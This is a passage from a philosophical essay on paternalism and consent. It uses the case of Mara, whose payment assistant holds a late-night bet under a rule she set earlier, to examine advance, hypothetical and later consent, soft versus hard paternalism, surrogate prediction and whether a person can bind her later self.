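| Cholbi | The intervener takes over a power through which she forms or pursues her aims | Be at least minimally rational, so that her own will authorises the interference |
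| Parry | The intervener uses her good as a justification without her permission | Permit others to act for her good, and still be in force when they do |

On all six accounts, advance consent can remove the wrong of overriding a choice. Mara's case is harder because her rule and her later order to ignore it both express her judgement. If the assistant follows the rule because its makers think her earlier self was wiser, they are substituting their judgement for hers. The judgement would still be hers if the assistant followed the rule because she had told it in advance what to do in case she later objected. Her rule doesn't cover later objections, so on all six accounts it is weaker consent than it could have been.

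A clearer case would be a person's choice about how a decision gets made. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of "nudging" people towards better decisions, argues in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that when people would prefer not to make a decision themselves, respecting that preference is the opposite of paternalism. His point is easiest to accept when the person still has that preference at the time the decision has to be made.

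### Can a large enough benefit outweigh a voluntary choice?

Nothing so far shows that the wrong of paternalism always outweighs its benefits. Arneson argues that even someone who believes in a right to run one's own life should not treat it as absolute. Any right can be violated in trivial as well as serious ways. Taking a person's spare shirt button, for instance, violates her right to her property. Paternalistic restrictions range from a seat belt law to a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice. Their benefits vary too, and may include saving a life. So in some cases a very small loss of self-determination will prevent a very large harm, and Arneson calls it fanaticism to insist on the right even then.

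Arneson tests Feinberg's principle with Tom, whom he calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom wants to die because of a passing disappointment, such as somebody else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Arneson stipulates that Tom is neither ill nor mistaken, and that he knows he would get over it. A soft paternalist could hold back a real person like Tom long enough to find out whether all of that was true. If it was, Feinberg's principle would protect the choice. Feinberg accepted this, and called a similar case the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal. Arneson thinks the case shows that the principle is wrong. In his view, people have a duty not to throw away the opportunity that a life gives them, and others may enforce that duty in extreme cases.

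Arneson also objects on grounds of fairness. Some people are good at making decisions, largely because of their genes and upbringing, and would gain little from paternalistic laws. Others are bad at it through no fault of their own. They tend to have worse lives already, and they suffer most of the harm when society leaves everyone alone. He suspects that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers".

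In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) says she would grab the arm of someone who was about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen. She draws on psychology to argue that many everyday choices are similar, because people misjudge risks even after being told the facts. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked despite decades of health education and heavy taxes. Conly would ban cigarettes, preferably by stopping companies from making them rather than punishing smokers.

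Conly sets four conditions for a coercive measure. The activity it targets must work against people's own long-term aims, and the measure must be effective. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including how much people hate it. It must also be the most efficient way of achieving the goal. Her clearest example is New York City's ban on adding trans fats to restaurant food. Trans fats raise the risk of heart disease, and a year-long voluntary campaign had not reduced their use. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%. Hardly anyone has a particular taste for trans fats, so diners lost almost nothing. By contrast, Conly would leave licence-plate collectors alone because collecting is what they want to do, even though she cannot see the appeal.

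Conly corrects only mistakes about means, so to justify stopping Mara's bet, she would need evidence that Mara cares more about keeping the money than about the excitement of betting. If the night is really worth $1,000 to Mara, Conly's argument doesn't justify stopping her. Arneson allows that a person's aims may themselves be mistaken, but his argument requires a very large harm, and losing $1,000 that Mara can afford to lose is not one. Conly's argument also gives a payment company no authority to write its own rules, because she wants a democratic government to make general rules and rejects individuals interfering with one another.

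Defenders of sovereignty can reply that Conly misunderstands what they respect. Cholbi, answering her, says that any power of judgement can go wrong, so respecting people's judgement means respecting something fallible. He draws on Ian Carter's idea that we should treat other adults as "opaque", which means that once someone is above a minimum level of competence, we should not let what we notice about their reasoning ability decide how we treat them. A judge does something similar when she disregards hearsay that she privately believes. On this view, the assistant's makers may be right that Mara is bad at probability and still not be entitled to act on it.

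Feinberg looked for a non-paternalistic reason for any paternalistic law that seemed sensible, as in the debate over helmet laws. Arneson responds with the example of a law requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. He would still think the law a good one even if everyone knew the danger, the reckless had bought insurance and the hunters would feel no remorse. If he is right, preventing harm to the reckless themselves must always have been much of the reason for the law.

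A third reply, which Cholbi gives, is that sovereignty is weighty but not absolute. A large enough benefit can justify paternalism, and the benefit must be larger when the interference affects a more fundamental power. Parry's account is harder to adapt, as van Oosterum argues from Parry's earlier work. If a competent refusal makes someone's good inadmissible as a justification, it seems to do so however much good is at stake, and then nobody could justify saving Tom. Parry's defenders might answer that one can wrong a person without acting wrongly. For example, someone who breaks a promise to a friend because they stopped to help a car accident victim wrongs the friend but does the right thing. But in that case the reason for breaking the promise is the victim's need, whereas the only reason to stop Tom is his own good, which his refusal is supposed to exclude.

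The weighted version of sovereignty therefore looks more defensible than the absolute one. It still protects most of what competent adults do, because most foolish choices harm them far less than death would.

### Soft paternalism at the unsafe bridge

Soft paternalists avoid this weighing by asking whether the choice was voluntary. Mill says that people may seize the traveller at the damaged bridge without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and he does not desire to fall into the river. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that the man does desire to cross. People often want something without wanting its consequences. So holding him back does interfere with him and needs a justification. The obvious one is that he is missing a fact he would almost certainly want to know, and hearing it will take him a minute.

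Feinberg turned this thought into a general account of voluntary choice. Grill summarises his conditions for a perfectly voluntary one, and Mara's bet could fail any of them:

- **Competence.** The person must not be, for example, a small child or extremely drunk. Mara might have been drinking since six.
- **No coercion or duress.** Someone to whom she owes money might have threatened her unless she raises it tonight.
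- **No subtle manipulation.** The betting site might have timed an offer for the hour when she usually gives in.
- **No ignorance or mistake.** She might believe that ten losses in a row make a win more likely.
- **No distorting circumstances.** These include strong emotion, excitement and time pressure, such as a countdown on the screen.

Hardly any real choice fully meets all of these conditions. Feinberg therefore asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to reverse. Suppose Mara is tired and has had two glasses of wine. Her choice to bet $20 is voluntary enough. Her choice to bet the $30,000 she has saved for a flat may not be, since she could not get the money back if she lost. If she spent the $30,000 on a car that she could return within a month, the standard would be lower than for the $30,000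 bet. When a choice is not voluntary enough, soft paternalists may delay it, supply information or point out an error in reasoning.

Grill challenges Feinberg's theory with his own version of the bridge case. This traveller wants to live and is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but he has miscalculated whether it will hold. We have checked more carefully and are confident that it won't. His decision is better than most that people make, but it will kill him. If it counts as voluntary enough, Feinberg's theory requires us to let him cross, which Grill finds unreasonable. Feinberg could answer that when death is at stake, even a small miscalculation makes a choice insufficiently voluntary. We may then stop the man and show him our figures, but it is still unclear what we should do if he reads them and disagrees.

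Any threshold also creates sudden jumps. On Grill's reading, Feinberg thinks that a voluntary choice invalidates the person's good as a reason for stopping them, rather than merely outweighing it. If one traveller's choice to cross a bridge falls just short of "voluntary enough" and another's just meets it, saving the first man's life is an excellent reason to stop him, but saving the second man's life is no reason at all. A weighted view avoids this because it can protect a choice gradually more as the choice becomes more voluntary.

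Soft paternalism can also be criticised for allowing too much interference. Arneson notes that a sovereign nation may base its policies on false theories. Nobody thinks that the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop a policy merely because it rested on demonstrable errors. If personal sovereignty resembles national sovereignty, it is unclear why it should lapse whenever a person is misinformed. A soft paternalist can answer that one government can tell another that it is mistaken. In Mill's example, nobody can make the traveller understand before he steps onto the bridge, so holding him back gives others time to warn him. This answer justifies holding him only for as long as the warning takes.

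Pope argues that Feinberg's flexible standard stretches soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Conly likewise objects that Feinberg counts acts as involuntary when people are quite willing to perform them but are not thinking very clearly. She doubts that anyone can draw the line, because a motorcyclist who knows the accident figures may still not vividly imagine a brain injury, and people spend much of their lives only "sort of" knowing the relevant facts.

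One way to check for this is to ask what the person could do to meet the standard. If Mara can place her bet once she has waited half an hour and correctly stated her chances, the assistant is checking her choice. If every right answer leads to another question, or if no gambler could meet the standard for a $30,000 bet, then whoever designed the check has banned large bets and should defend the ban as hard paternalism.

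### Incapable, or just unwise?

People may also call someone incompetent merely because they dislike her decision. A patient who refuses the recommended treatment is more likely to have her capacity questioned than one who accepts it. Requiring more competence for riskier choices makes this problem worse. Under that standard, Mara might be competent enough to keep her savings but not to bet them, even though her state of mind is the same.

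The usual reply is that capacity depends on how a person decides, not on what she decides. Feinberg says the same about voluntariness, which he distinguishes from reasonableness. As Grill observes, the point of opposing paternalism is to protect choices that are not perfectly reasonable. It would protect none of them if only reasonable choices counted as voluntary. Similarly, under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. The reply also explains the difference between saving and betting. A mistaken decision to save does Mara little harm, so there is less need to check how she reached it.

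Ben-Moshe describes a case that tests whether people will stick to this. Mr. R., a married father of three, can no longer move or breathe unaided after falling from a horse. A few days later, after his doctors have explained his condition, he asks them to disconnect his ventilator. He has full decision-making capacity, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because the trauma has distorted who he is.

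If capacity depends on process, the intern cannot say that Mr. R. lacks it merely because his request is out of character. She can still argue for overriding him, but that would be hard paternalism. Ben-Moshe thinks it would be easier to justify than overriding a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, because the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own values and not to society's. But he acknowledges that a patient may not care what some truer version of himself would want. Mr. R. also did not consent in advance, because he told his wife what he would prefer but gave nobody permission to refuse him later. Mara's rule does give that permission, so it is more than evidence of her values.

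In practice, process and outcome are hard to separate, especially when assessing appreciation, the requirement in medical ethics that a person believe the facts apply to her. An assessor who thinks a bet is foolish can always say the gambler does not truly appreciate the risk. Cholbi admits that it is often hard to tell someone who is reasoning badly from someone who has lost the ability to reason, and gives addiction as an example.

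A bad choice can be a good reason to check a person's capacity, as long as it doesn't also determine the result. The check should use questions whose answers don't depend on agreeing with the questioner, such as "How likely are you to lose the whole $1,000?" rather than "Do you really think this is a good idea?" Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that people can fail to respect someone even while giving her reasons, for example by flooding her with them and pressing for a quick answer. An assistant that sent Mara twelve warnings and a ten-second timer would create the kind of time pressure that Feinberg lists among the distorting circumstances.

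If Mara answers correctly, is sober and can cover the loss from her savings, her choice is voluntary enough for a $1,000 bet. A soft paternalist then has no reason to stop her, and a hard paternalist would need to show a much greater harm. Only the rule she made 40 days earlier could still justify the hold.

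## Can consent a person never gave justify an intervention?

Suppose instead that Mara never made a rule. She is sober, the money is hers, and the assistant holds the $1,000 anyway. When she complains, the company replies that she would have agreed to the hold if someone had asked her on a calm afternoon. It admits that she never agreed, but claims that her hypothetical consent can take the place of actual consent.

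### The insurance argument

Gerald Dworkin gave the best-known version of this idea. He argued that prudent people would take out "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions, much as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. Nobody actually agrees to such a policy, so the argument depends on what rational people would agree to.

They would agree to such a policy only within limits. Dworkin thinks the case for intervening is strongest when a decision is dangerous and hard to reverse, when people make it under extreme stress, or when they don't really grasp the risk. He also puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use a less restrictive method when one exists, even if it costs more. Such a policy would barely cover a $1,000 bet that Mara can afford, but the case for protecting her $30,000 for the flat would be stronger.

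John Rawls reached a similar view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it, their talents or their aims. He thinks they would authorise others to act for them when their reason or will fails. Those others should follow the person's settled aims or, if they don't know them, protect "primary goods" such as liberty and income, which are useful whatever a person wants. *Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025) opens with a passage in which Rawls insists that the failure of reason and will must be "evident". A sober gambler who can state the odds shows no such failure, so Rawls's principle gives the company little help.

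Donald VanDeVeer objected to treating an ideally rational person's consent as a real person's consent. A perfectly prudent person might never smoke, climb a mountain or bet on a horse, so their consent could justify forbidding all three. In *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), he asks instead what this particular person would agree to, given her own values, if she knew the relevant facts and her judgement was not impaired. The two tests can give opposite answers about Mara. A prudent stranger would welcome the hold, while Mara, who enjoys the excitement and can cover the loss, might reject it. VanDeVeer's test has the advantage of relying on her own values, but a legislature can hardly apply it to millions of people whose values differ.

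### Two objections

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. He begins with the two main reasons for thinking it has none.

One objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until somebody uses it. Likewise, a runner who would have won in better weather gets no medal. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to Rawls's imagined social contract, which he thought was no contract at all.

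The other objection, which Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument, grants that hypothetical consent might matter and then tries to show that it is idle. Applied to the unconscious patient who needs blood, it runs as follows:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons. She fears death, say, and loves her family.
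3. "Because" is transitive here. If A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

It is hard to reject the second step by saying that her consent rests on nothing. Of all the situations we could have imagined, we chose one in which she is awake, presumably because she could then respond to her reasons for living. Defenders of hypothetical consent usually want it to be more than a guide to what is right, but someone could make the weaker claim that it is only evidence. Similarly, a Christian who asks "What would Jesus do?" can treat the answer as an excellent guide without thinking that Jesus's doing something makes it right.

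The objections are stronger together. Jeremy Waldron distinguishes theories in which consent matters because it engages a person's will from theories in which it matters because it reflects her reasons. Mara never said yes, so her will was not engaged. If her reasons are what matter, the company might as well cite them directly and leave out consent.

### Why the reasons may not do all the work

Enoch accepts the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument and rejects the last. He compares the argument with one about chemistry. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but several different structures can make it soluble, so philosophers call solubility multiply realisable. A biologist can give a good explanation by saying that a substance is soluble, even though some physical structure underlies its solubility. This explanation may be better than the physical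 one, because any of the other structures would have had the same effect.

Hypothetical consent can work the same way. The patient might have agreed out of fear, blind trust in doctors, duty to her children or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whatever her reason, the fact that she would have agreed is what matters. People who actually consent also have reasons for doing so, and nobody concludes that their consent makes no difference.

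This reply works better for some imagined conditions than for others. It clearly works for "if she were conscious" and "if he knew the bridge was unsafe", because we don't care why the person would then agree. "If he were rational" is more doubtful, because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept, which is the point of the Transitivity Argument. That would be a problem for the insurance argument, whose imaginary customers buy their policies because they are rational. Enoch allows that the difficulty may disappear if "rational" means only being effective in pursuing one's own aims, whatever they are. But a defender of Dworkin who adopts this definition ends up with a view much closer to VanDeVeer's.

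The remaining objection is that hypothetical consent leaves a person's power to consent unused. Enoch answers that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on what actual consent is for. Hypothetical water can't replace real water, for example, because we want water to quench thirst and hypothetical water can't do that. So we first need to know what actual consent is for.

### Five patients and a salt cellar

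Enoch considers this question using five patients who all need a transfusion to live. Two are awake and refuse it, one because she is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection and the other because he is terrified of needles. Two more are exactly like them but unconscious. The fifth is also unconscious but would happily have agreed.

Enoch is confident that doctors may treat both the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is less sure about the other cases, but quite sure that treating either Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating her needle-fearing counterpart, and he tries to explain why.

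Both unconscious patients would have refused the transfusion if awake, so what they would have said can't explain the difference between the cases. What they would have said if rational can't explain it either, because the difference remains even if we stipulate that a rational version of the man would not fear needles and a rational version of the woman would not hold her religion. Enoch thinks it would remain even if both approved later. Later approval looks like a more promising explanation because we easily picture him relieved and her distressed, but her religion might forbid accepting the blood without regarding it as bad to have received it, leaving her perfectly content afterwards. If both would instead be upset to find out, hiding the transfusion from the man still seems much less bad than hiding it from her.

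Enoch explains the difference by how deep each refusal runs. The man may see his fear as a nuisance he would be glad to lose. In terms Enoch borrows from Harry Frankfurt, the man has a desire to avoid the needle and a higher-order desire not to be moved by it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse and also wants to be someone who refuses. Treating her goes against a commitment that makes her who she is. Enoch uses the term "non-alienation" for the concern that a person's life should fit the commitments she identifies with.

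We can resent being overruled even when none of our deep commitments is at stake. Enoch describes asking for the salt at dinner and having his daughter refuse to pass it, for the sake of his health, even after he insists. Going without salt will hardly change his life story, but she has still wronged him, because the salt on his dinner is his to decide about. This authority over his own choices is sovereignty. Enoch thinks actual consent sometimes matters because of our deep commitments, sometimes because of sovereignty, and often because of both.

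| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | What counts against giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her religion | Sovereignty and non-alienation |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses out of fear | Sovereignty |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her religion | Non-alienation |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse out of fear | Nothing serious |
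| Unconscious, no objection | Would agree | Nothing serious |

Hypothetical consent can address the concern for non-alienation, as long as the imagined conditions bring out the person's deep commitments and filter out desires she would rather not have. It cannot address the concern for sovereignty, because if the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, what he would have decided in another frame of mind is irrelevant.

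One objection is that only deep commitments now matter, and consent is again irrelevant. Enoch replies with the case of an unconscious man who is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone but who, faced with death, would give in and ask for blood. The man's commitments weigh against a transfusion that he would consent to. Enoch isn't sure what the doctors should do, but he suspects that the case differs both from that of a believer who would hold firm and from that of a patient with no such beliefs. If it does, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. This is rather slight support, since it rests on a judgement he makes only tentatively. But he also says he would not much mind losing the point, because a theory of deep commitments would give defenders of hypothetical consent most of what they wanted.

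Sovereignty leaves a little room to interpret what a person has decided. An editor who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her decision, but not if she insists that it isn't a slip. Similarly, an assistant could ask Mara to confirm an order to send $10,000 when she has never sent more than $1,000, but once she confirms the amount, her decision is clear.

The distinction also weakens the political use of hypothetical consent. Enoch observes that a dictatorship that happened to govern in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because its people would have no say. He concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. Dworkin's insurance policies may still be sensible laws, but a government's authority to enact them must come from something other than hypothetical consent.

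### Is it really about benefit?

Pope took the title of *Monstrous Impersonation* from Isaiah Berlin, who used the phrase for the trick of equating what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. The person a hard paternalist stops is usually protesting, so it is false to say that she consents. It may be accurate to say that some improved version of her would consent, but it is unclear why that version has any authority. Pope allows that a few consent arguments overcome this difficulty, but argues that even they ultimately rely on the good that the interference does.

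In his dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope (2002) instead defends hard paternalism openly on grounds of benefit, under seven conditions. These include that the harm is significant, the restriction is likely to work and do more good than damage, no morally preferable and less restrictive method is available, and the evidence for all this is strong. Pope also reports that Feinberg, in the last of his four volumes, conceded that paternalistic reasons have a little weight, after earlier claiming they had none.

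Husak reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He thinks paternalism is justified when it is reasonable, and that five things make it more clearly so: a small intrusion, a valuable aim, a good chance of success, a person badly placed to decide, and an intervener who stands in the right relationship to her. Some philosophers define the reasonable as whatever rational people would agree to. Husak doesn't dispute that definition, but notes that such agreement is not actual consent. On his view, Mara's company should stop appealing to what she would have said and defend the hold on its merits.

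Part of this criticism does not apply to Enoch. The best evidence is the example of the unconscious Christian Scientist. He stipulates that the transfusion would be good for her, perhaps as good as for anyone else, so benefit alone cannot explain why treating her is worse than treating another patient. Her own commitments count against treating her, even if her religion is false.

But in her case we imagine that she would refuse, and that counts against intervening. When we imagine that someone would consent, the intervention also has to benefit them. Doctors give blood to the fifth patient to save her life, and nobody would transfuse a healthy woman merely because she would have agreed to it. The patient's hypothetical consent removes an objection to helping her, and saving her life is the reason to help. Enoch mentions this kind of structure as one possibility. If it is the right one, Pope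 is correct that these arguments need beneficence, but would be wrong to infer that consent contributes nothing.

In any case, Enoch's defence covers very little of what Pope attacks. Hard paternalism overrides people's voluntary choices, and hypothetical consent cannot satisfy their sovereignty. Enoch leaves open that doctors might be permitted to treat the conscious man who fears needles, but they would then be overriding him because his life is at stake and his fear is shallow, which is the kind of weighing Pope recommends.

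So the company's reply to Mara fails, because she made a decision at 1 a.m. and it was hers to make. The reply would be much better if a betting site had raised her automatic top-up from $20 to $1,000 while she was under anaesthetic, and the assistant had to accept or decline before she woke. The assistant would then have no decision of hers to override, so it could reasonably decide based on what she cares about.

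### Approval afterwards

Perhaps the company should wait for the morning, when Mara may be grateful. Dworkin proposed betting on later approval only for parents. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1976) turned the proposal into a general theory based on actual consent. On Carter's account, paternalism needs a justification only if the person had a right to do what the intervener prevented. Consent given before or after the interference can provide that justification. It is also enough if the person is disposed to consent, meaning that she would consent once she had the relevant facts or someone had corrected an error in her logic.

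Waiting for approval is impractical because the intervener has to act first. Husak complains that it is no use telling Billy's father that he will learn only when Billy grows up whether he may withhold the ice cream. Billy may also change his mind several times, and it isn't clear which of his opinions would count. He may grow up stubborn or stupid. He may also be killed by a bus next week, but that wouldn't mean his father had been wrong about the vegetables.

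Chwang answers that bad luck can also undermine prior consent. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but somebody tampers with the records and the surgeon operates, reasonably believing she agreed. He operated without consent if we judge him by the facts, but did nothing wrong if we judge him by his evidence. Chwang asks that we treat later consent the same way. If the bus comes, Billy's father in fact lacks consent, but his evidence still entitled him to act on a well-founded expectation of it.

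The answer is fair, but it has a drawback that Chwang acknowledges. If we judge by the evidence, the intervener's authority comes from the justified expectation of consent rather than the consent itself. At the moment of acting, the intervener has only a prediction about what somebody will say. Subsequent consent then closely resembles hypothetical consent, and it seems to fall equally short of respecting the person's sovereignty. Sun also doubts that later approval can keep consent valid after a person has revoked it, as Jessica did at the cliff edge.

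What people say afterwards can still guide what to do next time. In *Weak Paternalism*, an extract published on The Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten considers a man who condemns the people who pulled him back from an unsafe bridge. Ten thinks they did nothing wrong if they could not have known he would object, but that his condemnation makes any further interference wrong. If Mara is furious in the morning, the company can no longer claim to expect her thanks.

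### Interventions that produce their own approval

If later approval were enough to justify an intervention, an intervener could get it by changing the person. In the passage that Fernández Núñez quotes, Rawls warns that the prospect of later consent does not justify "assaults on one's convictions and character". In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagines two perfectly rational people of different religions and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's faith. Rawls says that we may not subject them to it, even though each would come to accept the new beliefs sincerely.

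Later approval normally carries some weight because the person judges what happened by standards that the intervener did not supply. A forced convert judges by standards that the conversion itself supplied. The convert would approve whether the new faith was wise or foolish, so the approval is not evidence either way. Carter's theory addresses such cases by denying that consent justifies an interference when the intervener has gained it by "warping" the person's preferences.

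Warping is harder to define. Chwang first tries treating brainwashing as an ordinary change of mind, in which the opinion the person held before the treatment should count for more. That doesn't cover children in a religious cult, who never held an earlier opinion, or ordinary upbringing, in which parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later judge those restrictions. Chwang suggests looking at how the approval came about. A man pulled back from a bridge uses his own reason to judge the intervention, whereas brainwashing bypasses a person's reason. Chwang admits that his account of good and bad causal routes is vague, and notes that prior consent needs such an account too, since a person can be brainwashed into agreeing beforehand.

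Some influences change a person more slowly. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Suppose Mara's brother takes over her accounts for a year, keeps her away from friends who gamble and tells her every week that she is hopeless with money. Afterwards she thanks him and asks him to carry on. She may be right to, but a year of hearing that she cannot manage money would probably have produced the same thanks even if she had been managing it well. Holding a payment until breakfast leaves her judgement as it was, so her gratitude for that would be better evidence. An AI system that talks to her every day could influence her more like her brother did.

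### How well can anyone guess?

Relying on hypothetical consent requires knowing what the person would have chosen. When a hospital patient cannot decide, doctors commonly ask a relative for a "substituted judgement", the decision the patient would have made.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies that put hypothetical medical scenarios to patients and, separately, to the people who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed treatment.

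Advance directives do not seem to fix this. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Ditto, Danks, Smucker and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had named. Some surrogates saw a directive the patient had filled in, and some also discussed it with the patient, but neither made their predictions of the patient's wishes significantly more accurate. This may partly be because surrogates project their own wishes onto patients. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Fagerlin, Ditto, Danks and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions resembled their own wishes more than the patients'.

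A statistical model might predict an incapacitated patient's wishes better than relatives can guess them. In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate those wishes from what similar people want. VanDeVeer's objection also applies here, because a Christian Scientist who would refuse a blood transfusion may share her age, sex and postcode with thousands of people who would accept one.

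Earp, Porsdam Mann, Allen and colleagues (2024) try to answer that complaint in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose adapting a large language model to one person, using material such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what she would want. Because it would draw on her own words, it might detect the religious commitment that a model of the general population would miss.

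Such a system is hard to test. Researchers can ask healthy volunteers what they would want in various emergencies, hide the answers from the model and count how many it predicts correctly. That measures how well it predicts what people say about illnesses they don't have. Husak points out that young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but that people who acquire the disability frequently want to go on living. A model could match every volunteer's answer and repeat their mistake about what they would want once disabled. Researchers can't check its predictions against the answer that matters, which is the one the unconscious patient would give today.

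A model that always predicted correctly whether a person would consent might still be predicting the wrong thing. It would predict that the unconscious man who fears needles would refuse treatment, but Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him anyway, since he would gladly be rid of the fear. To serve non-alienation, a predictor has to distinguish the commitments a person stands by from the anxieties and habits she would disown, and her emails will contain both.

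If a predictor could do this too, and never made a mistake, doctors could learn from it everything they need to know about whether a treatment fits the patient's life, but sovereignty would still be unmet. In a case Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil, you want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would happily lend it if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you learned both facts from a perfect predictor, you would still have to ask him. Mara's assistant can also ask her, since she is awake and has just told it what she wants.

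## Can a person bind their later self?

At 1 a.m. on day 40, Mara wants the opposite of what she wanted when she made her rule, and the rule doesn't cover that conflict. Suppose she had added one sentence to it: "If I tell you at night to ignore this rule, keep to it anyway." The argument for holding her to such a clause has four steps:

1. A person may permit others to interfere with her in matters that are hers to decide.
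2. She may also waive her right to revoke that permission.
3. If she has waived that right, her later refusal does not cancel the permission.
4. So others may hold her to the clause even while she refuses.

The disputed step is the waiver. Few people dispute step 1, which surgeons rely on every day, and step 3 only explains what a waiver is. Sun denies that anyone can waive the right to revoke consent about their own body, though her claim does not cover property.

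Waiving this right is odd because the company behind the assistant has in effect promised Mara that it will hold the payment, and someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If a friend has promised to drive you to the airport and you decide to take the train, the friend is free to stay at home. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asks what happens when someone releases us from a promise that we were supposed to keep even if they released us. The law mostly avoids the problem because it enforces promises to other people but not a promise to oneself, which Schelling calls a vow.

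People give up rights permanently when they make a gift or sign a loan, but then someone else gains a claim to the money. Only Mara has an interest in her $1,000 staying where it is, so her clause is closer to a vow than to a gift.

### Freedom to give up freedom

Mill considers a man who sells himself into slavery. The law in most countries would treat the sale as void, and Mill approves. People normally leave a man's choices alone because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable. A slave's staying provides no such evidence, because he can't leave. By selling himself, he has given up every later use of his liberty, and Mill denies that the principle of freedom can require that a person be "free not to be free". Gerald Dworkin, quoted by Sneddon, takes the main point to be preserving a person's liberty to make future choices. Saunders notes that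 the ban does not seem to fit Mill's own principle, since the man harms nobody else.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, replies that this confuses how many options a person has with her right to decide what to do with them. Options are good to have, but people sensibly trade them for other goods. Someone who keeps a woman's options open by stopping her from giving away all her possessions is still overriding her for her own good. Feinberg says the same of dragging a man from a police state into a democracy when he wants to stay. The man gains freedom of action, but others have violated his sovereignty.

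Feinberg extends his comparison between people and nations to argue that a person can give up even their sovereignty. Suppose the Canadian Parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and Soviet military threats then prevented the union. Canada could reasonably complain that the threats violated its sovereignty, even though they preserved its independence. If a nation can use its sovereignty to give that sovereignty up, Feinberg sees no contradiction in a person doing the same.

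The comparison can also support Mill. Under a traditional doctrine of British law, Parliament's sovereignty prevents it from binding its successors, because a later Parliament must be equally free to repeal whatever an earlier one enacted. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "continuing" omnipotence and contrasted it with "self-embracing" omnipotence, which a lawmaker could use to limit its own future powers. Feinberg's argument requires personal sovereignty to be self-embracing. His Canadian example shows that this idea makes sense, but not that people have self-embracing rather than continuing sovereignty.

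He is more persuasive when he separates the right to make an agreement from the right to have it enforced. A state that refuses to enforce slavery contracts is declining to provide a service. It doesn't punish anyone for signing one, and the two parties can go on living as master and slave for as long as both are willing. Likewise, Mara may have a right to write her clause even if no one has a duty to enforce it.

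Her clause is also far from slavery, since it covers one kind of payment for 90 days. Mill accepts that ordinary life requires people to limit their freedom in some ways, but he doubts that any engagement, except perhaps one about "money or money's worth", should leave them with no liberty at all to withdraw. Mara's clause is about money, but the reason for the exception doesn't seem to apply to it. Debts and sales bind people largely because someone else is relying on them, and Mill thinks that encouraging another person to build plans on a promise creates new obligations to that person. Nobody has made plans that depend on Mara being unable to bet, so Mill would probably let her withdraw, while Feinberg would hold her to the sentence she added.

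### Three situations at 1 a.m.

How much depends on the waiver varies with what has happened to Mara since she made the rule.

Mara may have lost decision-making capacity. She may, for example, be too drunk to say how much she is betting, or to remember the figure when the assistant repeats it. Revoking a permission is a decision, and she cannot make it in that state, so her permission stands whether or not she waived the right to revoke it. A soft paternalist could defend a short hold even without the rule, but the rule also lets her choose beforehand who steps in and what they may do.

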